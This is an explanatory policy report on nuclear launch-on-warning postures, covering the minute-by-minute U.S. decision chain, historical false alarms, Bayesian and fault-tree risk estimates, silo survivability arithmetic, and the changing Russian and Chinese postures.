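# Reducing Launch-on-Warning Postures and Keeping AI out of Nuclear Launch Decisions

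## How a launch on warning works, minute by minute

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any incoming warhead has exploded. The United States and Russia have been able to do this since the Cold War, and China appears to be acquiring the ability. The purpose is to save missiles in fixed silos, which an attacker can target if it knows where they are. A government that waits for the explosions may have fewer missiles left to fire back. The drawback is that detection, assessment, a decision by the head of state and the launch itself must all fit within the flight time of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is about thirty minutes between Russia and the United States. Proposals to relax the posture try to give leaders more time. The shortage of time is also a large part of what makes automation attractive, so it bears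 on proposals to keep artificial intelligence out of launch decisions.

Launch on warning entered official U.S. war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, but the idea is older. An earlier National Security Archive collection records that the first American missile-warning radars gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, and that satellites made launch on warning more workable in the early 1970s. By 1968 the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, had on file a history that recommended launching on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the ICBM fields.

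### The terms

The alternative to launching on warning is to ride out the attack, then retaliate with whatever weapons survive. Both are choices about when to fire, whereas high alert, or prompt-launch status, is a physical condition in which a crew can fire a missile within minutes of an order. A state needs some missiles on high alert to launch on warning, but it can keep missiles on high alert and still intend to ride out an attack.

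American officials usually say "launch under attack", to convey that they would first have confirmation of an attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, defines it as the option to fire American ICBMs after Russian missiles have left the ground but before they destroy their targets. This is hard to distinguish from launch on warning, because the confirmation still comes from sensors and nothing has yet exploded. Scholars and critics mostly use "launch on warning" for both. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon that Congress had required, used "employ before destruction" instead because they found that both phrases carried too much "conceptual baggage".

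The dispute over terms reflects a real distinction between having the option to launch on warning and depending on it. Chambers and colleagues report that successive U.S. administrations have kept the option while maintaining a policy of not relying on it for deterrence.

### The American chain

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a public timetable for the American response to a Russian ICBM attack, counted from the moment of the Russian launch. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, and wrote from outside government, so his times are an informed reconstruction rather than official figures.

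**Detection.** About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust from the missile's engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to the Pentagon's war room, to U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and to NORAD, the joint U.S.-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

**First assessment.** By minute four, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts weigh the signal against the international situation, because an attack is less believable in a calm period than during a war. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), a summary of Strategic Command's partly censored missile-warning rules, reports that the rules for regional theatres differ, accepting some risk of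 false warnings in exchange for earlier alerts.

If confidence in the warning is medium or high, officers notify the president and convene a conference with whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about the ninth minute. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and recommend an option. Officers will probably have held lower-level conferences first, which they can end when a warning proves false.

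**Radar confirmation.** Between minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and computers refine the predicted targets. Under a rule that specialists call dual phenomenology, two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must agree before the system treats a signal as a real threat. In Blair's sequence, the president has already heard the options by the time the radar data arrive.

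**The decision.** The president deliberates from about the tenth minute to the seventeenth. No one else has to agree. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others may be on the line, but Blair notes that some have failed to join in time in exercises and real alerts, and that participants only listen unless the president asks for their views. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other specialists, describe a less mechanical process. They report that the Pentagon has rewritten the conference scripts to sound more like conversation, and that a launch is one possible outcome, not the default.

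**The order.** At minute seventeen, the president tells the war room which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a code. The war room writes a message about half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It sends the message to the crews between minutes eighteen and twenty.

The crews spend about two minutes authenticating the message, assigning targets and unlocking the missiles. The ICBMs start leaving their silos at minute 22, in a salvo that takes five minutes. Nobody can recall the missiles once they have launched. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

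In the same timetable, American submarines begin to fire only at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers reach their targets eight to twelve hours later. The pressure to launch quickly therefore comes almost entirely from ICBMs. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait, though the United States does not keep them on alert from day to day. A missile in a silo can only be launched before the warheads arrive or left where they may destroy it.

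### What is left for the decision

Subtracting the time taken by Blair's steps from the flight time gives the time left for the president. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a missile fired from a submarine off the American coast, assuming a fifteen-minute flight. The actual flight time depends on the submarine's location and target.

| Step | Minutes used | Left of a 30-minute flight | Left of a 15-minute flight |
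|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, assessment, conference and briefing | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Sending the order; crews authenticate and unlock | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Firing the whole ICBM salvo | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Allowance for the earliest arrivals, at minute 27 | 3 | 7 | not applied |

Seven minutes is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), which gives the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". The two estimates may differ mostly because they start counting at different points. A president who will not consider a launch until radars have confirmed the attack might wait until minute fifteen, which would leave two minutes in Blair's own timetable.

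Estimates of how long the final technical steps take also vary. NTI puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for warning and decision together. A 1975 report from the RAND research organisation, among the National Security Archive's documents, put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair estimates that the first missile would leave five minutes after the decision and the last one after ten. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and firing one missile takes less time than getting a whole force clear of its silos.

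By Blair's timings, launching on warning takes longer than a submarine attack allows. Any flight shorter than twenty minutes leaves no time to deliberate if the whole salvo is to escape, and if the flight is shorter than fifteen minutes, not even the first ICBM escapes. Using NTI's two-minute launch process instead gives the president three minutes on a fifteen-minute flight and none on a twelve-minute one. Launching on warning of a submarine attack would therefore require the president to decide almost immediately after being notified, or officials to skip some of the checks.

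A short-range attack could also target the national leadership instead of the silos. Chambers and colleagues judge this the most worrying threat to decision time, because a president who expects to die or lose contact with the forces may feel pressed to order a launch before that happens. The United States tries to reduce that pressure with a legal line of succession and with airborne and mobile command posts. These are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and send orders.

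### Russia's chain

Much less is public about the Russian process, which resembles the American one in outline. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that Russia too relies on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before its leaders authorise retaliation. Russia depends more heavily on ICBMs than the United States does, so it has more to lose by waiting. It also has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack kills the leadership. No minute-by-minute Russian timetable comparable to Blair's is available, and the American figures are a poor substitute because Russian warning sensors, procedures and distances from hostile submarines differ.

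### Who keeps missiles ready now

The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert were Russian or American. Such estimates have been harder to make since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic forces, expired and its official data exchanges ended.

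France and Britain account for the rest, a smaller share. Neither has missiles in silos, so neither faces the American choice between firing them and losing them. Their alert warheads are at sea. Britain has long said its patrolling submarine is at several days' notice to fire, so "high alert" in SIPRI's count covers quite different degrees of readiness.

India and Pakistan have traditionally stored warheads apart from their missiles, but SIPRI now thinks India, like China, may occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* gives SIPRI's figure for India as twelve. Too little is public about Israel and North Korea to say what they keep ready.

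China's posture is changing more than any other state's. The Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability. The department describes this as similar to launch on warning, since a warning allows China to launch its counterstrike before the enemy's first strike can detonate. It expects China to keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade.

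The report's evidence covers most of the steps in a launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, about the time Blair allows for the first American assessment. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert, which would give China its own two-sensor check. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch under attack would require. China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch.

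Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the silo fields with commercial satellite images and has not found enough evidence to confirm that figure, though the Pentagon may be drawing on other intelligence. A loaded silo may also hold a missile without its warhead, which cannot be launched on warning however quickly early-warning satellites detect an attack. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that they believe China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage, though some missiles may go to higher readiness during exercises. SIPRI estimates that perhaps 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026.

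*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that China is likely adopting launch on warning, but that outsiders cannot be certain how much authority it will delegate or how much verification of a warning it will require. Those two choices will determine how dangerous the posture is. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) interprets the expansion as an attempt to ensure that China could still strike back at the United States, and finds "real limits in readiness". China's government says that its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first still stands. Launch on warning is compatible with that pledge in principle, because the counterstrike responds to an attack already launched, but if the warning is false, China will have struck first without meaning to.

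### Four forms a change can take

A state can move away from launch on warning in several ways, which differ in what they require of other states.

A **unilateral step** is a change one state makes without requiring anything in return, though it may invite others to follow. For example, a president could remove the launch-on-warning option from the war plans, or order crews to make some missiles slower to fire.

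**Reciprocated unilateral steps** are changes that two or more states each decide on their own to make, either in response to the other or because they expect the other to act. NTI has proposed something close to this, in which the United States and Russia would each announce plans to take a percentage of their strategic forces off prompt launch within three to five years, and would discuss procedures for observation and inspection as they went.

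A **political commitment** is a public promise between states that is not legally binding. A state that breaks one damages its reputation, and the other side may stop showing restraint in return. An example would be a joint declaration that no state will adopt a prompt-launch posture.

A **treaty** is legally binding, and an arms control treaty usually provides for verification, meaning agreed ways for each party to check the other's compliance. NTI's more ambitious proposal would suit a treaty, though states could also adopt it through a looser agreement. It would allow each side to keep several hundred warheads ready for prompt launch, with a second group days or weeks from readiness and a third even further from readiness. New START limited how many strategic warheads each side could deploy, but not how quickly it could launch them.

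## False alarms and the chance of a mistaken launch

The main objection to launching on warning is that a government could launch in response to an attack that is not happening. Warning systems constantly produce false indications, because a satellite sensitive enough to detect every missile also detects other sources of infrared on the ground and in the atmosphere. The danger depends on how many of these indications get past the checks meant to screen them out.

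The best public figures on false alarms are old and come from the United States. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of response. Duty officers first compare data in a missile display conference. If the threat looks possible, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference, and measures to protect the forces begin. The president joins at the third level, the missile attack conference.

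| Level | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 |

A rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch prompted two of the four threat assessment conferences. Computer errors caused the other two, which are the best documented of the four false alarms described here.

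### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live displays. It showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that they were not real. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski.

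The alarm reached a threat assessment conference, one level below the president. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received data directly from some of the sensors, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

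Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was closer to the event, but he also had reason to be reassuring.

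He was too confident about the repair. He wrote that new rules for connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that four months later test data passed as real on two successive days, both times while a general was monitoring the test. Operators recognised both errors quickly and no forces moved. NORAD never established exactly what had gone wrong in November. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, which might have been human error, computer error or both.

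### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of them. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. Soon the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

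The fault was in a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD continuously transmitted messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Officers did not believe the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts were receiving reports of different attacks.

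Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the command centres recognised the error within two to three minutes. Closing the incident took longer, and NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, covers roughly half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but the conference itself triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, but stayed on the ground.

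Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and reproduced it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that this second alarm stopped short of a threat assessment conference, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists it as one.

One of these alarms may have come closer to reaching the president than the conference records suggest. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association,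 dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet case rests largely on the recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported an American launch and then four more. According to RFE/RL, the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a missile, and the program meant to filter out such signals had failed.

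An alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on Petrov's interview with the Washington Post. Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes, partly on a guess. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars showed nothing, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, but they would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first.

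Petrov could not have launched anything himself. According to Chatham House, his report prevented a situation that could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have readied the command chain to carry a launch order. Nobody outside the Soviet leadership knows what would have happened if he had reported the warning as genuine. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) found that the system could apparently detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. His superiors would therefore also have had grounds to doubt a report of five missiles.

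### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. The radars were working correctly. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

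The Norwegian rocket alarm is usually said to have gone further than any other. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* follows the common account, in which President Boris Yeltsin received his nuclear briefcase, consulted his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The rocket fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so it is not reliably known when officers identified the rocket.

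A former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", a judgement that Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) goes on to question. Podvig rates it three out of ten in the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. The Russian nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger. The dramatic account is therefore weak evidence that Russia nearly launched, though even the sceptics accept that the radars raised an alarm over a harmless rocket.

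### The risk as a product

A mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, a failure to expose it in time and a leader who then decides to fire. A simple formula puts these together:

*mistaken launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm survives checking × chance that a leader who believes it launches*

Only the alarm rate is supported by much data. There were four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about 2.7 a year. As an illustration, assume that there are three serious alarms a year, that one in 1,000 has not been identified as false by the time the president must decide, and that a president who believes the warning launches half the time. There would then be 0.0015 mistaken launches a year, or one in about 670 years. If the fraction is one in 100 instead, the interval falls to about 67 years. The public record is not enough to determine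 which figure is closer to the truth.

The reforms affect different factors in the chance of a mistaken launch. Separate test computers, more discriminating sensors, and notice of rocket launches that reaches radar crews all reduce the number of alarms. But a system tuned to ignore more signals may miss a real attack. Independent sensors and warning data shared between states make a false alarm less likely to survive checking, while AI that assesses warnings could make that more or less likely. De-alerting adds hours or days in which to find the mistake and prevents a leader who believes the alarm from firing the affected missiles at once.

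Removing the launch-on-warning option from the war plans changes the leader's decision. A government committed to riding out an attack will wait for explosions before retaliating, and after a false alarm there will be none. This protects even against errors that no one has anticipated, as long as the leader keeps to the plan under pressure.

The formula understates the risk if each factor is an average over calm and tense years, because all three factors rise together in a crisis. Both sides exercise and move their forces, so sensors detect more activity. Analysts are more willing to believe a warning, and leaders are more willing to act on it. One side may also take the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to the American alert. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed official who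 could only hope that the Soviet Union had comparable safeguards.

### How much a warning proves

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening on the telephone and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer was strictly supposed to call in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

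The duty officer was right to want more than a high-confidence radar warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. The odds of an attack after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the warning is during an attack than without one. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, the chance of a serious false alarm is 1 in 10,000, and the sensor detects 99% of real attacks. An alarm is then 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900 times more likely if an attack is under way than if one is not. Multiplying the starting odds of about 1 to 1,000,000 by 9,900 gives odds of 0.0099 to 1, a probability of about 1%. Even with a sensor this accurate, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because real attacks are so rare.

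An independent sensor might also detect 99% of attacks and wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 false alarms. Its confirmation would multiply the odds of a real attack by another 990, to 9.8 to 1, or a 91% probability.

| Situation | Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | One sensor | 1% |
| Calm | Two independent sensors | 91% |
| Calm | Two sensors; 1% of the first one's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second | 47% |
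| Calm | The same, with 10% shared | 9% |
| Calm | The same, with 50% shared | 2% |
| Crisis, prior of 1 in 1,000 | One sensor | 91% |
| Crisis | One sensor; the second should see the attack but does not | 9% |

A president who launches whenever the probability of an attack is 91% will fire at a non-existent attack about one time in eleven. The crisis figure is more troubling because it involves no additional evidence. A warning from a single sensor, which would justify almost no concern on a quiet day, raises the probability to 91% only because the president already thought an attack was a thousand times more likely. If that belief was mistaken, the warning does not correct it.

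The middle rows show that a second sensor quickly loses its value when it shares a cause of error with the first. If only one false alarm in a hundred can fool both, a warning that both sensors confirm is about as likely to be false as real. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the apparent attack of November 1979 showed up at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the displays were all repeating the output of one NORAD computer, so together they amounted to one piece of evidence. The officers got a second piece of evidence from the direct lines from the sensors.

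Requiring detection by both infrared and radar protects against false alarms from sunlight on clouds and many equipment faults, but not against errors like the one in 1995. A research rocket has a hot exhaust and a solid body, so it can register on both. The two sensors can establish that a rocket is flying, but its purpose has to be inferred from its path, the number of missiles and the political situation.

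### Published estimates

Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. In *Accidental Nuclear War: A Risk Assessment* (1986), Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott treated false alarms as random events and compared the time needed to resolve them with the time available before a launch on warning. They estimated how often a false alarm would still be unresolved when that time ran out, but not whether a leader would then launch.

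In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the annual probability of such a war between Russia and the United States. They combined a fault tree, which maps the failures that must coincide, with a model of randomly timed alarms and crises, and took their inputs from past incidents and public information about the warning systems. Their 90% ranges run from roughly 1 in 100,000 to 7 in 100, depending partly on whether a false alarm could cause a launch at any time or only in a crisis.

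That range is too wide to show how worried a government should be, and it should not be reduced to a midpoint. It is useful for showing which unknowns matter most, above all how a leader would respond to a convincing alarm with only a few minutes left. No leader is known to have faced that situation, so the model depends on an assumption about it. Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett later compiled 60 incidents and 14 routes to nuclear war in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), but did not calculate an overall probability.

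### Safety or luck

Defenders of the system answer that people caught every one of these alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because staff had evaluated the false data correctly and prevented any irreversible reaction. They added that starting bomber engines is many steps short of an attack. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses their findings to defend today's land-based missiles against the charge that false warnings nearly led to war. Brown was confident that human safeguards would "catch all false alerts".

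Much of this is sound. Several separate pieces of evidence contradicted the American alarms within minutes, and the direct sensor lines that exposed them were a deliberate part of the system. In 1980 the changing number of missiles also made the attack implausible, which helped the officers. The simulated attack in 1979 was coherent, but officers still recognized that it was false.

Critics doubt that the same safeguards would hold in worse conditions. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been more dangerous if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis in relations. Sagan also thought that blaming a 46-cent chip let officials avoid asking why the system had been built so that one chip could cause false warnings. GAO testified in 1985 that the earlier false warnings had brought American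 forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown expressed confidence in public, but the National Security Archive reports that he told Carter after the 1980 alarms that he considered the situation "very serious".

The absence of a mistaken launch does little to settle the disagreement over how likely one is. About 47 years have passed since November 1979. If the risk had been 1% a year throughout, the chance of no mistaken launch in that time would have been 62%, compared with 95% if the risk had been 0.1% a year. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to two. It does count strongly against a constant risk above about 6% a year, because the chance of a clean record would then have been about one in twenty or less.

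These figures assume that the future will resemble the past, and most of the alarms in the sample occurred outside acute confrontations. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, but remained almost unknown for many years. The Soviet and Russian record is even thinner, and the outcome of the 1983 Soviet false alarm depended partly on one officer's guess. The evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that American crews in ordinary times are good at catching their own computers' errors.

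Within days of the June 1980 alarms, Odom's *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* urged Brzezinski to move the United States away from responding on short warning. Odom wanted forces and a command system that could ride out even a very large attack and retaliate under the president's control "at a time of our choosing".

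## What launching on warning protects, and whether one state can give it up alone

Odom's advice works only if enough weapons survive a large attack to retaliate with. Defenders of launch on warning would rather not rely on weapons surviving. An attacker cannot destroy a missile that has already left its silo, and killing the president achieves less once the launch order has gone out. But their main claim is that launch on warning deters attacks, because a state that cannot be sure of destroying its enemy's missiles has less reason to attack.

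Chambers and colleagues explain how this might affect a Russian planner. If the planner were confident of destroying the American ICBMs in their silos, and the bombers and submarines at their bases, Russia could hope to leave the United States with a small force and no choice but to give in. The planner can't be that confident if the ICBMs might already have been launched. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, makes the same point about today's missiles.

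Chambers and colleagues add that haste makes the American response harder to predict. A Russian leader hoping to frighten Washington into backing down would have to consider that a president with minutes to decide might fire hundreds of weapons. But the haste that is supposed to deter Russia also makes a false alarm dangerous.

### How many missiles the option saves

The United States has about 400 ICBMs, each in its own silo and each carrying one warhead. If Russia aimed two warheads at every silo, and each had an 80% chance of destroying its target, a silo would survive only if both warheads failed, a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). About 16 of the 400 silos would survive. Russia would have used 800 warheads to destroy 384 American ones, and 800 is more than half of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy.

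The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 4 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 |
| 65% | 140 | 49 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 30% | 280 | 196 |

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. Even 200 would survive an attack with two warheads per silo only if each warhead had no more than about a 30% chance of destroying its silo. Public information cannot settle which assumption is better, because silo strength and the accuracy and reliability of Russian missiles are secret. The estimate of sixteen surviving missiles is best treated as pessimistic for the United States.

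The attacker does not know the true figure either, because nobody has ever carried out such an attack. If the chance of success is equally likely to be 95% or 65%, it still averages 80%, but one silo survives in the first case and 49 in the second.

Most American missile warheads are on submarines. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,370 strategic warheads are on ballistic missiles. Subtracting 400 for the ICBMs leaves about 970 on submarines, close to the 981 that the Congressional Research Service lists for September 2022. Some submarines are always in port, where an attacker could destroy them. If half the submarine warheads were at sea, about 485 would survive, about 30 times as many as in the 16 silos. One submarine with 20 missiles, loaded at the 2022 average, carries about 90 warheads.

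On these assumptions, the United States would have about 500 missile warheads left if it rode out a surprise attack, and about 885 if it launched every ICBM before the attack arrived. In a crisis the Navy could send more submarines to sea, which would raise both totals and make the ICBMs a smaller share. Launching on warning could save about 385 warheads, but the United States could retaliate on an enormous scale without it.

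Whether the extra 384 matter depends on what it takes to deter an attack. In *Trump's Nuclear Review*, Edelman, Creedon and three other former officials and advisers (2026) argue that the United States must threaten what Russian and Chinese leaders value most: their regimes, security services, armed forces and arms industries. They also want enough weapons to deter both countries at once. Five hundred warheads may be too few for that many targets. But if the prospect of losing a few dozen cities would deter any leader, 500 is more than enough.

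A Russian first strike would also leave fewer targets to hit. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after such a strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. An American president who hastily fired ICBMs at those silos would achieve little.

### The value of doubt

Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. Let *q* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the whole ICBM force will escape. With 16 survivors otherwise, the attacker expects this many missiles to remain available for retaliation:

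*400 × q + 16 × (1 − q)*

If the attacker puts the chance of a launch on warning, *q*, at 50%, it should expect 208 missiles to escape destruction. If *q* is 10%, the expected number is 54, more than three times as many as survive when the attacker is certain the missiles will stay in their silos. That average includes a one in ten chance that the attack hits only empty silos. A small doubt about American intentions may therefore provide much of the deterrence, which matters when judging how much deterrence the United States would lose by making a promise that other states cannot verify.

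Some of the deterrent value of silos does not depend on launching early. In *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, Kadlec (2026), the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence policy, told Congress that the land-based missiles set "an impossibly high bar" for a comprehensive attack on American nuclear forces. An attacker has to use hundreds of warheads on the silos whether the president intends to fire the missiles on warning or leave them in place. Kadlec also called the ICBMs the "most responsive leg" of the nuclear forces and "highly survivable". If they are likely to survive an attack, there is less reason to fire them on warning.

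Loading more warheads on each missile would strengthen the case for firing early, because a president would lose more by waiting. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* (2026) says that the ICBM force could carry twice as many warheads as it does now. Edelman and colleagues favour adding warheads from the reserve, and Congress has told the Pentagon to study and plan for doing so on Minuteman, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). With two warheads per missile, the same 800-warhead attack would destroy 768 American warheads instead of 384, so Russia would gain more by striking.

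### Russia and China

Russia and China have missiles on mobile trucks as well as in silos, but Chambers and colleagues report that both countries keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or in port in peacetime. A parked launcher is an easier target than a silo. Suppose that 100 mobile launchers are divided equally among ten garrisons, and that an attacker aims two warheads at each garrison, each with the same 80% chance of success. Those 20 warheads would destroy an average of 96 launchers, while destroying an average of 96 missiles in 100 silos would take 200 warheads.

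Once the launchers have left their garrisons, the attacker has to find them. If it destroyed 30 of the 100, 70 would survive. Dispersal can therefore preserve much of what launching on warning protects, without forcing the state to decide within minutes whether to start a nuclear war. But dispersal requires hours or days of notice, and the other side may see it as preparation for an attack.

Russia and China usually keep their nuclear forces in garrison, which Chambers and colleagues take as a sign that neither seriously fears a surprise American strike. But a state that plans to fire before the warheads arrive could be expected to do the same, so this is weak evidence about Russia in particular. Russia would give up more than the United States by promising to ride out an attack, because it relies on ICBMs and many of its submarines are in port.

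How much China would gain from launching on warning depends on where its warheads are. If 100 of its silos hold armed missiles, an American attack with two warheads per silo would leave about four of those missiles. But if most of its warheads are still in storage, as SIPRI's estimate implies, China needs those warheads and some mobile launchers to survive the attack, and crews to bring them together afterward. As it arms more silos, it will have more to gain from launching on warning.

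China also has to consider American missile defences, which might stop a handful of missiles but not a hundred. The United States plans to add interceptors in space, with flight tests due in 2027 and 2028 (Arms Control Association, 2026). Submarines could give China a force that survives without firing early, if they are at sea with their warheads and can avoid detection. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific.

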